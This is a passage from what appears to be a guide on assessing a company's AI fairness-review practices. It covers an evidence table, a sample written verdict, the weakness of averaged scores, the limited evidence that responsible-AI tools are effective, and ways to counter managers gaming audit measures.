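| No AI feature ships before a fairness review | Contradicted | Very high | Six reviews in the sample came after release, and 24 features have no record | Compare the dates for all 96 recorded reviews, and look for other traces of the missing 24 |
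| Reviewers can detect serious bias | Undetermined | Low either way | A high approval rate could mean early fixes or careless reviewers | Submit ten planted cases, along with some features that have no fault |
| Reviews have changed some features | Supported | High for three features, moderate for a fourth | Interviews match dated records | Compare submitted and released versions of more features |
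| Applicants are treated more fairly as a result | Undetermined | Low either way | Nobody has compared results for applicants with and without the changes | Measure the gaps between groups in both versions of each changed feature |
| Staff apply the value where no procedure requires it | Undetermined | Low either way | Most of the evidence concerns the review | Ask about decisions that the review didn't cover, and look for records of them |

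The second verdict holds even if all 24 reviews with missing records took place on time, because six other reviews were late and the promise covered every feature. The assessor would have to withdraw the verdict only if all six dates turned out to be wrong, which she can check in the version history.

She should also write the verdict in words, because people will quote it. It could read:

"The company runs a genuine fairness review, which changed at least three features last year. It did not keep its promise to review every AI feature before release. At least 30 of 120 features had a late review or none on record. We could not determine whether reviewers catch most serious bias or whether applicants fare better as a result. The company should not tell customers that it reviews every feature before release."

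The company can fairly ask her to include its explanation and the steps it has taken since, but it would be unfair to ask her to replace the second sentence with the approval rate.

### What an overall score would hide

Managers often prefer a single number. Suppose the company turns its results into five scores and averages them:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Fairness policy complete | 100% |
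| Staff who finished ethics training (57 of 60) | 95% |
| Features with a review on record (96 of 120) | 80% |
| Survey respondents who feel safe raising a concern (36 of 45) | 80% |
| Features reviewed before release (estimate) | 64% |
| Average | 84% |

If the pass mark is 80%, the company passes, even though it broke its only specific promise about fairness at least six times and has no record of a review for another 24 features. Even if the estimate of timely reviews were as low as 49%, the average would still be 81%. The company could raise its score next year by sending the last three employees to training, without reviewing any more features on time.

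Different weights would help a little, but an average would still let a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. Training staff, for example, doesn't make up for the harm to an applicant rejected by an unreviewed tool. If the company must have one number, it should report the share of features reviewed before release, because it promised those reviews. Otherwise it should set a minimum for each measure and treat missing any of them as an overall failure.

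### Whether these practices improve AI systems

A company could do well on every procedural line of the verdict and still not help anyone. There is little evidence on whether the recommended practices make AI systems fairer or safer.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reviewed how people test responsible-AI tools, such as software that measures bias, documentation templates and workshop guides. They started with a list of 243 tools, chose 27 for variety, and read 37 publications about them. Most of the evaluations examined whether people found a tool easy to use. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed whether the tool was effective, and the two that studied effectiveness described it as "initial effectiveness". One tested a workshop guide in a classroom, and the other tested one in a series of pilot workshops.

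A tool can be easy to use without changing anything. In a typical test, one person tries the tool on a well-known public dataset. In one study, participants were told they would make the decision for their team. A real engineer who finds a bias has to persuade a manager to delay the release. The test leaves out this step, where many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed got stuck.

Berman and colleagues searched for tools in late 2022 and read only public documents, so they may have missed good internal studies. They also didn't intend their selection to be representative. But newer research hasn't supplied the missing evidence. The later review by Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments. Frimpong's comparison and Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews, both from 2026, cover how organisations and people behave but don't measure results for the people affected.

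Without good studies, an assessor can't assume that a recommended practice makes a company's customers better off. This is a reason to measure the effect in each case, but not to drop the practice, since a lack of good studies isn't evidence that it fails.

Companies could produce better evidence themselves. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education and medicine, where researchers compare people who received a new treatment or teaching method with similar people who didn't. The hiring-software company could pick 60 of next year's 120 features at random and give them a second reviewer. It shouldn't withdraw its existing review from half its features, because applicants might suffer. If the average gap between age groups in the released versions is three points for the features with a second reviewer and five for the others, the second reviewer may well be worth the cost. The company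 would still have to check that the difference wasn't due to chance. It might also underestimate the benefit, because engineers who learn something from the second reviewer will use it in their other features.

### What happens when a measure is rewarded

If the company responded to the verdict by linking managers' bonuses to the share of features reviewed before release, the share would probably rise to nearly 100%, and some of the improvement would be real. But a manager could also raise it by asking for five-minute reviews or relabelling an AI feature as ordinary software. Power cites a large body of research on this kind of gaming, and on organisations that come to care more about a procedure than its purpose. He also cites studies in which too much control weakened people's own motivation to do good work. For example, an engineer who used to test for bias because it bothered her may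 start running only the tests the form requires.

The company can reduce gaming by not tying pay to the number. The assessor can also make her checks harder to predict.

Surprise sampling works well against teams that behave only when they expect a visit. Suppose a company neglects its reviews in four months of the year. An assessor who always examines March may never notice. If she picks three months at random after the year has ended, she has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the neglected months. If she picks four, the chance is about 86%. The records must be safe from editing before she picks, or the company could alter them once it knows which months she chose.

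It helps to rotate both the measures and the reviewers. If the assessor examines the timing of reviews one year and the quality of the reviewers' reasoning the next, a team can't prepare for just one of them. Moving reviewers between product teams makes them less likely to be lenient with friends. However, a new reviewer knows less about the product, and nobody can follow a trend if the measures change every year. A sensible compromise is to keep a few measures fixed, such as the share of timely reviews, and rotate the others.

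A follow-up visit shows whether a remedy lasted. The assessor should return after about six months, draw a new sample and repeat the test the company failed. She should also check that the problem hasn't moved elsewhere. If late reviews have disappeared but the number of "AI features" has fallen from 60 to 35, she should check whether the company now calls some of them ordinary software.

She should be willing to remove checks as well as add them. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* warns that organisations which monitor activities with uncertain results tend to become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. If a form hasn't changed a decision in two years and nobody has used it to investigate a problem, the company could probably drop it and give the reviewers more time to examine the features.
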